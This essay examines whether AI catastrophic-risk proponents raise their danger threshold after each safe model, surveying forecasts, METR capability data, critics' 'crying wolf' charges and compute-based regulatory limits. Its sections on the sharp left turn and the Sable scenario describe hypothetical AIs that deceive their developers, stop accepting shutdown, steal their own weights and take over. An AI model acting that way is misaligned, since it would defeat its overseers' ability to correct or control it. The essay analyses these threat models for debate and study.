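# Does the AI danger threshold move each time a new model proves safe?

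## What is the danger threshold, and what could it mean for it to move?

The danger threshold is the level of capability above which people could no longer stop or correct an AI whose goals conflict with theirs. Proponents of the catastrophic-risk argument hold that such a level exists, that AI companies are working towards it, and that crossing it with present methods would probably kill everyone. *More Was Possible*, Collier's September 2025 review, dates the core of their case to blog posts and white papers written mostly between 2005 and 2008. Developers have since released successive generations of AI models without catastrophe. Critics say that proponents respond to each safe release by moving the threshold higher. Proponents reply that they never tied the danger to a particular generation, and that it is correct to revise an estimate after a safe result.

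### Models, generations and superintelligence

Most of the systems at issue are large language models. To build one, engineers arrange billions of numbers, called weights, in a repetitive mathematical structure. They then train the model for months, running an optimisation algorithm over trillions of words to gradually adjust the weights. The resulting weights determine what the model does, and nobody can read them as a programmer reads code.

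A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A generation is a major step in one developer's series, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4. The company chooses the version number, which doesn't measure capability. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-4.1 two months later. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable for the public and Claude Mythos for approved organisations. The public version has stronger safeguards against misuse.

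METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, provides a rough common scale in its running series *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, then estimates the task length at which each model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Developer | Release | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
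| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026, restricted access | probably at least 16 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | – |
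| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November 2026 | – |

The first three figures come from an older version of the test set. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than real jobs, so METR warns against reading an eight-hour figure as a professional's working day. It also considers anything above 16 hours unreliable, and it does not measure every release. The growth is clear even without these figures. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay from the research group Forethought, says that the best models of 2019 were barely coherent, that those of early 2023 were fluent but did little better than guessing on hard science questions, and that later models outscored experts with doctorates on such questions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the model behind those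 two names had solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing.

The danger threshold need not coincide with either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) reports the company's view that GPT-6 Astra likely marks its onset. Superintelligence is a higher bar, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises a fictional takeover in which an AI called Sable steals its own weights and starts a pandemic before improving itself into a superintelligence. A company can therefore announce AGI without AI having crossed anyone's danger threshold, and an AI could in principle cross the threshold before anyone would call it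 superintelligent.

Alignment is the work of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. Saying that an AI has a goal does not imply that it has feelings. A chess engine "wants" to win in the sense that it defends its pieces and lays traps. An AI is misaligned if it pursues a goal its makers did not intend.

When critics say that a generation proved safe, they mean that its release led to no catastrophe. A model can be safe in this sense and still do real damage. Chatbots have encouraged delusions in some users, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that act on computers by themselves) carried out cyberattacks. Neither is the loss of control that proponents have in mind.

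### The sharp left turn

The two best-known statements of the threshold claim come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, under another name, to build a superintelligence, but soon shifted its focus to the risks of doing so. Its president, Nate Soares, set out the "sharp left turn" in 2022.

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares expects that some team will eventually train an AI whose abilities carry over to fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, well enough for it to threaten the world more or less alone. The team need not train it for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without evolution selecting for rocket engineers. Soares also expects that, at the same point, the good behaviour produced by training will turn out to be shallow and will not carry over.

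Soares argues that training can make a system more competent without bringing its goals closer to what its operators want. Many unrelated tasks reward the same habits of accurate, useful thinking, because those habits rest on a simple logical structure. Training of almost any sort therefore pushes a system towards general competence, which Soares likens to a well that things slide into. That competence can serve many different goals, and no comparable well draws the system towards its operators' wishes. Competence also works against safeguards such as a trained habit of accepting shutdown, because an AI will achieve more of nearly any objective by staying switched on.

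The model for this is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left descendants, and it produced hunger and sexual desire, which led animals to survive and reproduce even though they could not reason about reproduction. Humans can reason about it, and they have invented condoms so that they can have sex without reproducing. Greater intelligence did not align their motives with the criterion that had shaped them.

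Soares illustrates the problem with an imagined company team called OpenMind. The team trains its systems in video games to follow goals given in plain English, to let designated characters remove them from play, and to avoid stripping the landscape bare in Minecraft. The systems also learn to answer moral dilemmas well, and the team concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the turn. Its skills keep improving outside the training environments, but it stops accepting shutdown and begins to deceive the team where deception is useful. Soares adds that none of this requires an AI to rewrite itself, since humans outstrip chimpanzees without being able to redesign their own brains.

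Some argue the opposite, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, has a section on this view.

### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares gave the claim its second form in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide AI development into two periods. Before the threshold, an AI is neither powerful enough to kill everyone nor able to resist people who try to change its goals. After the threshold, it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. This definition combines two abilities, and an AI might gain one before the other. Yudkowsky gave an older version of the idea in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism: "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal."

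*A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that engineers must do all their testing before the danger threshold but need the results to hold after it. Suppose a country is considering making someone called Bob its dictator, and first tries him out as mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but he knows that the townspeople are watching and can take the job away, and he never has the option of ordering an army to intimidate parliament.

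Researchers might try to close the gap by tricking a weaker AI into believing that it could seize power, then watching what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI weak enough to be fooled differs from one that has found a real opening and understands it in detail. They also think that reading the AI's internal states would not be enough, since researchers would still need an untested theory of how a mind changes as it grows more capable. Their analogy is Newtonian mechanics, which had an enormous record of success but fails near the speed of light. Before Einstein, the only signs of this failure were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

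Yudkowsky says the argument does not need a sudden jump in capability, while Collier thinks it fails without one. In the comments on a review by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, a defender of the book answers that gradual progress still leads from failures that people can observe and learn from to one that kills them.

### Why a safe model counts for little

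On either version, a proponent and a critic both predict that a model below the threshold will not cause a catastrophe, so when none occurs, the result does little to show which of them is right. The book compares AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings them five times as much money, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top one. A company that reaches a new rung and survives has learned that this rung was not the last.

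A proponent discounts survival as evidence because the model lacked the power to do worse. The proponent can also discount a model's good conduct in tests, because the sharp left turn implies that alignment achieved below the threshold may not last above it. Without the sharp left turn, a long run of well-behaved models would be encouraging even if all of them were too weak to be dangerous.

Soares anticipated the objection that this view is unfalsifiable. Soares replied in the post that a language model's skill with moral questions is weak evidence about alignment in either direction, and that it was fairer to say so before the result than after. Two things could change Soares's view. One is a technical understanding of intelligence that undermined the model behind the argument, and the other is AI passing certain capability levels without a sharp left turn, though Soares could describe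 those levels only as ones to recognise on sight. Soares also conceded, as an "inconvenient property" of the view, that people who doubt it now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late, because most of the early evidence is already in.

### What can change

When someone says that the threshold has moved, they may mean any of three things.

The date when AI is expected to reach the threshold can change while the threshold stays the same. For example, a forecaster might move the date from 2030 to 2035 because progress has been slower than they predicted.

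The capability level can change. Someone might have held that any AI with fluent speech and broad knowledge would escape control, then said after GPT-4 that only an AI able to run a research laboratory unaided would do so. Of the three changes, only this one moves the threshold in the strict sense.

The kind of failure people fear can also change, as can its expected cause. Barak remarks that researchers no longer really expect models to misread instructions like the monkey's paw, the charm in a horror story that grants wishes literally and disastrously. They now worry about an AI that understands its instructions and covertly pursues something else. Collier points out that in 2006 Yudkowsky assumed programmers would write an AI by hand and feared that its values would warp as it improved itself, whereas the 2025 book bases much of its case on the opacity of trained networks. The conclusion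 stayed the same while part of the support for it changed. That may be a fair complaint, but it does not concern the height of the threshold.

The threshold level and the date when AI is forecast to reach it are easy to mix up because the speed of progress connects them. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is some task length on METR's scale. If the length that models can manage doubles every *d* months, raising the threshold by a factor of *k* delays arrival by *d* × log₂ *k* months. The doubling time was about seven months between 2019 and 2024, and a newer estimate for the period since 2023 is 4.3 months. Models would reach a threshold ten times higher about 23 months later at the older pace and 14 months later at the newer one. So a forecast that slips by a year might reflect slower progress or a much higher threshold, and readers can't tell which from the date alone. The date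 could even move earlier while the threshold rises, if progress has sped up enough.

No proponent has fixed the threshold on such a scale. Yudkowsky and Soares define it by what an AI could do to people who tried to stop it, which depends partly on how strong those people's defences are. If defences improve, the true threshold rises even if nobody has changed their mind. A looser definition places the danger in "AI much more capable than today's". Someone who repeats this every year sets the threshold a little higher each time, even though the wording stays the same.

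### The charge in premises

Critics rarely state the full accusation. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, and Barak argue the part about evidence most forcefully. Put together, the accusation is as follows.

1. Warnings of catastrophe accompanied each new generation of models.
2. Each generation proved safe.
3. Proponents then placed the danger threshold at a higher level of capability.
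4. Proponents allow no result to count against their claim.
5. Therefore the claim deserves little credence.

Premises 1 to 3 are historical, and anyone can check them against what particular people wrote and when. Premise 1 depends heavily on the word "accompanied", because a warning that this model will be catastrophic differs from a warning, issued in the same month, about where the series is heading. Premise 4 is partly historical, because proponents have put on record what would change their minds. It is also partly about reasoning, because it raises the question of whether a claim about AI above the threshold has observable consequences below it. The step to 5 is about reasoning alone.

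Premises 3 and 4 are also hard to reconcile. A proponent who raises the threshold after a model proves safe has treated that result as evidence, at least against the old estimate. A proponent who never specified a threshold cannot have raised it, though their view may still be very hard to test.

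## Did anyone predict that a particular model would be catastrophic?

Critics can show that proponents made failed predictions only if someone said that a named model, or the next one due, would probably escape human control and cause a catastrophe, and the model then came out without causing one. A call to pause training, or to cap the computing power used for it, is not such a prediction, because people also take precautions against things they think unlikely.

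### What the critics say

In December 2024 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, moderated a panel on AI at the newspaper's DealBook Summit. He told the panellists that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said the public was starting to discount their warnings because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Roose was describing the public's reaction, and he did not name anyone who had expected a particular system to end the world.

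Sarah Guo, an investor on the panel, said that people had once thought the same of trains and electricity. A writer who later looked for such fears found doctors worried about "railway madness" and New Yorkers alarmed by deaths from overhead wires, but nobody who expected either technology to destroy humanity.

Soon after the 2024 US election, Brian Chau, who writes the newsletter From the New World, responded to a Bloomberg report that leading AI companies were having trouble getting further gains from scale. In *Progressive “Groups”, AI, and Diminishing Returns*, Chau wrote that proponents who had campaigned for regulation on the premise that scaling would never slow down now call diminishing returns obvious and "immediately move the goalposts". If proponents did change their minds about the speed of progress, they changed when they expect dangerous AI to arrive, and their danger threshold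 could have stayed the same.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the loudest doomers "oversold generative AI". He says that by announcing that language models were about to change the world, they gave AI companies free publicity and made governments want the technology. He worries about a "boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive". He also quotes with approval the essayist Casey Mock, who calls the doomers' predictions wrong "nearly without exception". But Marcus still wants society to prepare for AGI, and thinks that even ten or twenty years is not long.

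People who want to stop the AI companies also make this accusation. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) complains that the industry has for years called unimaginable risks imminent and that none has come to pass. As evidence, Jones links to a Washington Post report on a May 2023 statement by industry leaders and researchers. The statement called for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but gave no date.

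David Sacks, the venture capitalist who became the Trump administration's AI czar, wrote in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong." OpenAI released GPT-5 that same month.

None of these critics quotes a proponent saying that a named model would cause a catastrophe. Marcus has the most specific target, a tweet by the physicist Max Tegmark, but he complains that such projections put AGI far too near. A fuller list, the anonymous website *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), sorts its entries under AGI, superintelligence, the singularity, and jobs and society, and has no heading for catastrophe. Its early entries include a failed forecast by an optimist, Marvin Minsky, who predicted in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would arrive within three to eight years.

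### GPT-2

People who accuse those who warn about AI of crying wolf often cite GPT-2, the model that OpenAI supposedly considered too dangerous to release. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, it released only a much smaller version, saying it was concerned about malicious uses of the full one. It thought that people might use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate the production of spam, phishing messages and fake or abusive posts.

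These are all things people might do with a text generator. OpenAI did not suggest that GPT-2 might act on its own or resist correction, and METR puts the model's task length at two seconds. OpenAI published larger versions in stages over the following months and released the full model in November 2019, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

Critics can fairly cite the episode as a case where the caution exceeded the harm. But OpenAI never placed GPT-2 above the danger threshold, so nobody had to raise the threshold when the model proved harmless.

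### Yudkowsky on GPT-4 and GPT-5

On 29 March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4's release, TIME published an article in which Yudkowsky called for a worldwide end to large training runs. He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. This prediction depends on superhuman intelligence, and he did not say in the article which model would have it or when.

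The article mentions GPT-5 in a passage about a separate worry. Yudkowsky argued that if GPT-5 was as large a step over GPT-4 as GPT-4 had been over GPT-3, nobody could still justifiably say that it was "probably not self-aware". He was making a point about ignorance of what goes on inside the models, and about how people might be treating them, not forecasting that GPT-5 would escape control.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Yudkowsky the next day and worried that calling for a halt now would discredit those who called for it, because current systems were not yet dangerous. "And nobody is saying they are. I'm not saying they are," Yudkowsky replied, adding that the signatories of that month's open letter for a six-month pause were not saying so either. He later said that the present system was not smart enough to have a hidden schemer behind its outputs, but that a much more capable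 system might have one.

Patel then asked why they should not wait for GPT-6 before using up the public's patience. Yudkowsky gave several reasons:

- People seemed willing to listen now, and trying to time the moment cleverly might fail.
- Nobody knew how capable GPT-5 would be.
- By the time of GPT-5, businesses might have built an intermediate model into everything, making a halt harder both politically and technically.
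- Training methods keep improving, so models would go on getting more capable even under a fixed limit on computing power. A limit imposed later would leave less room before dangerous territory.

All of these are arguments for stopping early, and someone can accept them while believing that GPT-4 is perfectly safe.

In this answer, Yudkowsky came closest to making the prediction critics are looking for. Yudkowsky agreed that GPT-5 not ending the world was "more than 50% of where my probability mass lies". That puts the chance of catastrophe from GPT-5 below 50%, but Yudkowsky gave no figure, so it could have been 1% or 45%. If it was 45%, the best-known proponent thought that the next major model had almost an even chance of killing everyone. That is still not a prediction that it would, but proponents who say that nobody ever connected the danger with a particular generation of models ought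 to acknowledge the remark.

The rest of Yudkowsky's answer suggests that the doubt was about what GPT-5 would be able to do. Yudkowsky said that GPT-4 had in some ways gone a bit beyond where the method was expected to lead, and that it had been very hard to predict how fast these systems gained abilities. People could find out what GPT-5 could do by testing it once it existed. A forecaster in this position might think there was a real chance of disaster from the next model, then find that it was weaker than feared, without changing the threshold.

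By METR's measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete, GPT-5 was a full generation's step. That length grew about 27-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 54-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The comparison is rough, but it does not support the objection a proponent might raise, that the product OpenAI eventually named GPT-5 was a smaller step than the one Yudkowsky had been imagining.

### A public call for failed predictions

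The writer who checked Guo's claim about trains also looked for failed predictions about AI. This writer shares the proponents' worries and had often seen the accusation of crying wolf, but never an example of a failed prediction. Five published versions of the accusation, including an opinion piece in Forbes, didn't cite one either. So in December 2024 the writer asked on Twitter for a specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had proved false.

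None of the examples people offered met this standard. Some pointed to GPT-2. One cited a 2023 report in which The Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed strict rules for models above a certain size, but this was a proposal, not a forecast. Several accused Yudkowsky of making such a prediction, but he has repeatedly declined to give dates. The writer thought this was either to Yudkowsky's credit or an enormous cop-out, depending on one's point of view.

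The best candidate is a warning attributed to Stop AI, a protest group that practises civil disobedience. According to one reply, the group had warned on its website that any model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP risked a sudden takeoff ending in extinction, and had demanded the deletion of all such models. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total used in training roughly measures a model's scale.) The reply's writer could not confirm this because the warning was no longer on the site, but found it believable and called it the most straightforward example of crying wolf.

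If the story is true, it is a serious counterexample. Meta's Llama 2-70B, available to download since the summer of 2023, took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, so Stop AI would have set the danger threshold below models that the public was already using. If Stop AI later raised that figure, it would have moved the threshold in the strict sense.

The search had limits. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many were followers who agreed with the writer. It could not find deleted posts or private statements. The standard was also high, as the writer admitted, and it excluded statements that frighten people without predicting anything definite. In the same month, for example, an anonymous Twitter account responded to an experiment on Claude by warning that "you and everyone you love might be dead soon". One of the researchers complained that the account had made it sound as though the model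 had tried to escape in real use, though others thought the summary was fair. "Soon" is too vague to test, but readers who see enough posts like this may reasonably feel that someone is crying wolf.

The writer ended by saying that if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not emerged within ten years at most, by about the start of 2035, it will be fair to say that the safety community cried wolf. This deadline is more than most proponents have offered, but it tests only whether such an AI arrives. If one arrived in 2032 and did no harm, the deadline would give no basis for a conclusion.

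### Warnings with dates

Since mid-2025, well-known proponents have been much more willing to name years. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, Wong (2025) reported for The Atlantic that Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, thought the world was "two years away from something we could lose control over". Soares told Wong there was no longer time to put adequate technical safeguards in place.

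The statements of autumn 2026 go further, and many include probabilities. In September Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Marcus (2026) quotes both in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* and objects that proponents have never carefully explained how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting humanity gone to killing every last person. That objection would apply equally to a warning without a date.

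In November the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave "maybe 20%" to a broader outcome, that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from living normally, whether by killing or enslaving them or through side effects such as a major war (quoted in Wennerberg 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). Paul Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI and recently joined its board, put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Speaking as a private citizen, he also gave a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

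| Who | When | Claim | Open until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2023 | Smarter-than-human AI within 5 to 20 years | 2043 |
| Max Tegmark | August 2025 | Two years from something people could lose control over | August 2027 |
| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | AI company staff believe it could kill everyone this decade | about 2030 |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | More than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade | 2036 |
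| Buck Shlegeris | November 2026 | Maybe 20% chance that misaligned AI ends normal life within a year | November 2027 |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | About 10% chance of AI takeover in the next year | late 2027 |

These claims were all still unresolved in early December 2026. None refers to a particular model, although a forecast for the next twelve months comes close, since it can only be about models that companies are already training or will soon start training.

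A year without a catastrophe would also not refute most of these forecasts, since someone who gives a takeover a 10% chance expects no takeover. If Christiano's two figures cover the same twelve months, and a takeover requires an AI of the kind described, they imply about a 30% chance that such an AI, once built, would take over. So even if one were built in 2027 and did not take over, Christiano would have considered that the more likely result.

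Other proponents give lower odds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance that an AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at less than half, and calls loss of control that year realistic but unlikely. Mowshowitz also thinks some people are overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

Campaigners are more definite about the outcome but vaguer about when it will happen. Wennerberg mentions a Stop AI poster that reads "AI WILL KILL US ALL". *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a similarly firm claim, but only about what happens if someone builds a superintelligence. Neither gives a date by which its prediction could be proved wrong.

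*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a scenario with an unusually detailed timetable. In one of its two endings, an AI exterminates humanity with biological weapons in mid-2030. The year in the title is when the scenario's AIs become superintelligent. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. A reader could easily have missed the difference. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year can come well before the median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened.

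### GPT-5 and the arrival date

The episode that critics most often treat as a refutation began with the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said beforehand that the model was like an expert with a doctorate in every subject. The launch had technical bugs, and OpenAI abruptly cut off access to its older models before reversing the decision. GPT-5 achieved record benchmark scores, but many users thought it was worse than the older models in daily use.

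*David Sacks is correct*, on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprints in full a post by Sacks. In it, Sacks says proponents of a rapid take-off had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a godlike superintelligence. Sacks saw the opposite happening. The best models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another, which Sacks thought should be impossible in a take-off, and each was developing its own strengths. They also still needed people to set their objectives, prompt them and check their work. But Sacks added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, was less cautious and called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong".

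Sacks and Krishnan were arguing about when and how powerful AI will arrive. They claimed that GPT-5 lacked the abilities proponents fear and that AI was not on a path to acquire them soon, not that GPT-5 had those abilities and proved safe anyway.

The argument had a weakness even in August 2025. *AI 2027*, the most detailed take-off scenario in circulation, set the take-off in 2027, so a model released two years earlier could hardly refute it. GPT-5 was a large advance over GPT-4, but it looked like a small one partly because OpenAI had released several strong models in between, and people compared it with the latest of those.

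*The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a December 2025 article for MIT Technology Review, draws on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance. Most said they expected dangerous systems to arrive slightly later than they had thought a year earlier. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, pointed to the longer trend, in which the expected arrival of AGI had gone from many decades away to between a few years and 20. The article describes people who changed their estimates of when dangerous systems would arrive, but it does not report any of them raising the level of capability they consider dangerous.

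Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the magazine that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". The argument does work the same way for an AI built in 2027 or in 2060, but the public message has put more weight on imminence. Four months earlier, Soares had told The Atlantic that time had run out, and Tegmark had given a figure of two years. Critics who bring up imminence are responding to something proponents said, and proponents who use it to get attention should expect people to notice when the date is pushed back.

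In 2026 the date moved back towards the present. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes regular forecasts, and the change is clearest in those of its director, Daniel Kokotajlo. He estimates dates for two milestones. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team.

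| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Most likely year 2027, median somewhat later (team) |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 (team) |

Both pairs of comparable forecasts moved earlier, though the rows do not form a single series because the milestones differ. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the April post by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), is subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Someone who only wanted to protect a prediction from refutation would keep moving the date later and would have no reason to bring it forward to a year that is about to start.

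That post also contains a rare change to a numerical capability level. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need an 80% success rate on tasks that take a human three years, but lowered the task length to one year after seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Critics say proponents raise their requirements, but this change lowered one. An automated coder is only a step toward the danger threshold, so the change does not settle whether anyone has moved the threshold itself.

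The group has also graded its own predictions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the speed-up. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. In Kokotajlo's model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. METR's estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a total rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

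Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found the same pattern across forecasting in general, with nearly everyone expecting too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were furthest off. AI researchers did better but also expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematics problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of these problems,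 Navier–Stokes. Todd rates *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

The inference from GPT-5 that AGI was distant did not hold up for long, but other parts of Sacks's post have held up better. No company had pulled decisively ahead by November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models eight days apart, and companies were still leapfrogging one another as Sacks had described. METR's estimate suggests that AI can speed up its own development considerably without one model getting far ahead of the rest, at least at first.

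None of this shows that the catastrophic-risk argument is correct. Todd scored forecasts of capabilities, revenue and use, and a forecaster could be right about all of these and still wrong about whether capable AI would turn on people. The rapid progress of 2026 does remove one reason for dismissing the argument's proponents, the belief that the AI they fear is far off. It also undercuts any reassurance people took from GPT-5's disappointing launch.

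### "We never named a generation"

Proponents usually reply that they never said which model would be the dangerous one, and for the leading proponents the record largely supports this. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 were about misuse, and Yudkowsky said in 2023 that current systems were not dangerous. His remark about GPT-5 is a partial exception, and the Stop AI warning would be a full one if the report of it is accurate. The reply therefore rebuts the general charge of failed prediction. It also weakens the claim that proponents keep moving the threshold, because someone who never put it at GPT-4 did not have to move it when GPT-4 turned out safe.

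But a forecaster who gives no probability also gets no credit when nothing happens. The Brier score, a common way to grade probability forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave GPT-5 a 1% chance of ending the world scores 0.0001, while someone who gave it 40% scores 0.16. Someone who gave no number has no score, and cannot later say that their view predicted GPT-5's safety, since they would have said the same if their view had implied a 40% chance of disaster.

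By this standard, Yudkowsky deserves a little credit for GPT-4, because he correctly denied on record that it would be catastrophic. But Patel had just said the same thing, and most critics would have too, so the result does not favour either side.

The rule applies to critics as well. Krishnan claimed that imminent AGI had been "proven wrong" but did not say how soon "imminent" was, so nobody can score the claim exactly. Marcus was more careful. In the summer of 2025 he listed the weaknesses of language models, including hallucination, poor planning and the lack of a stable model of the world, and wrote that expecting all of them to be solved in 24 to 36 months "beggars belief". Because he gave a time frame, his claim can be checked in 2027 or 2028.

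Some critics now publish odds too. Ege Erdil, who with Barnett and Besiroglu accuses proponents of telling unfalsifiable stories, debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published in late November. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that the difference was not very large.

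Within a few years, forecasts like these will let people compare how well the two sides predicted capabilities. Forecasts about the danger threshold are harder to score. If 2027 ends without an AI takeover, Christiano's 10% forecast of one will get a Brier score of 0.01. But people may never be able to score Christiano's other forecast, a one-in-three chance that an AI able to overthrow the government will exist by then, because such an AI might not use that ability.

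## Are pauses, compute limits and company safety levels predictions?

When critics cannot quote a proponent forecasting catastrophe from a named model, they often point to the limits that proponents have asked for. For example, someone who wanted strict rules for every model above 10²³ FLOP seems to have been wrong about something, because people now use far larger models every day without catastrophe, but whether they were wrong depends on why they wanted the limit, what downsides it would have had, and which models had already passed it.

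### Six limits

The best-known limit comes from the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier, so the limit was just above the best public model. The letter argued that labs were racing to build systems that not even the makers could understand, predict or reliably control. The signatories wanted time to write shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. They raised the dangers, from propaganda and lost jobs to loss of control over civilisation, as questions, and gave no probability for any of them. They also put the burden of proof on developers, who should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects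 would be positive. Someone who accepts that standard can ask for a pause without believing that the next model is dangerous.

The other limits use computing power, which is easier to measure than "more powerful". In a 2023 report, the nonprofit The Future Society proposed a category for models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Their developers would have to accept outside audits and tight security, and pause or withdraw any model they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". That range included GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and which had been in commercial use for three years. The protest group Stop AI reportedly used the same lower figure, but nobody has confirmed this.

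The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A developer can contest the classification, and the European Commission can change the threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so at least one public model was above the threshold before the Act became law.

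California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost above $100 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* misstates the compute threshold as 10²⁵. Developers of covered models would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The models that companies had deployed by then probably all fell below the threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous. A year later, California reused the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 53, a milder law based mainly on disclosure.

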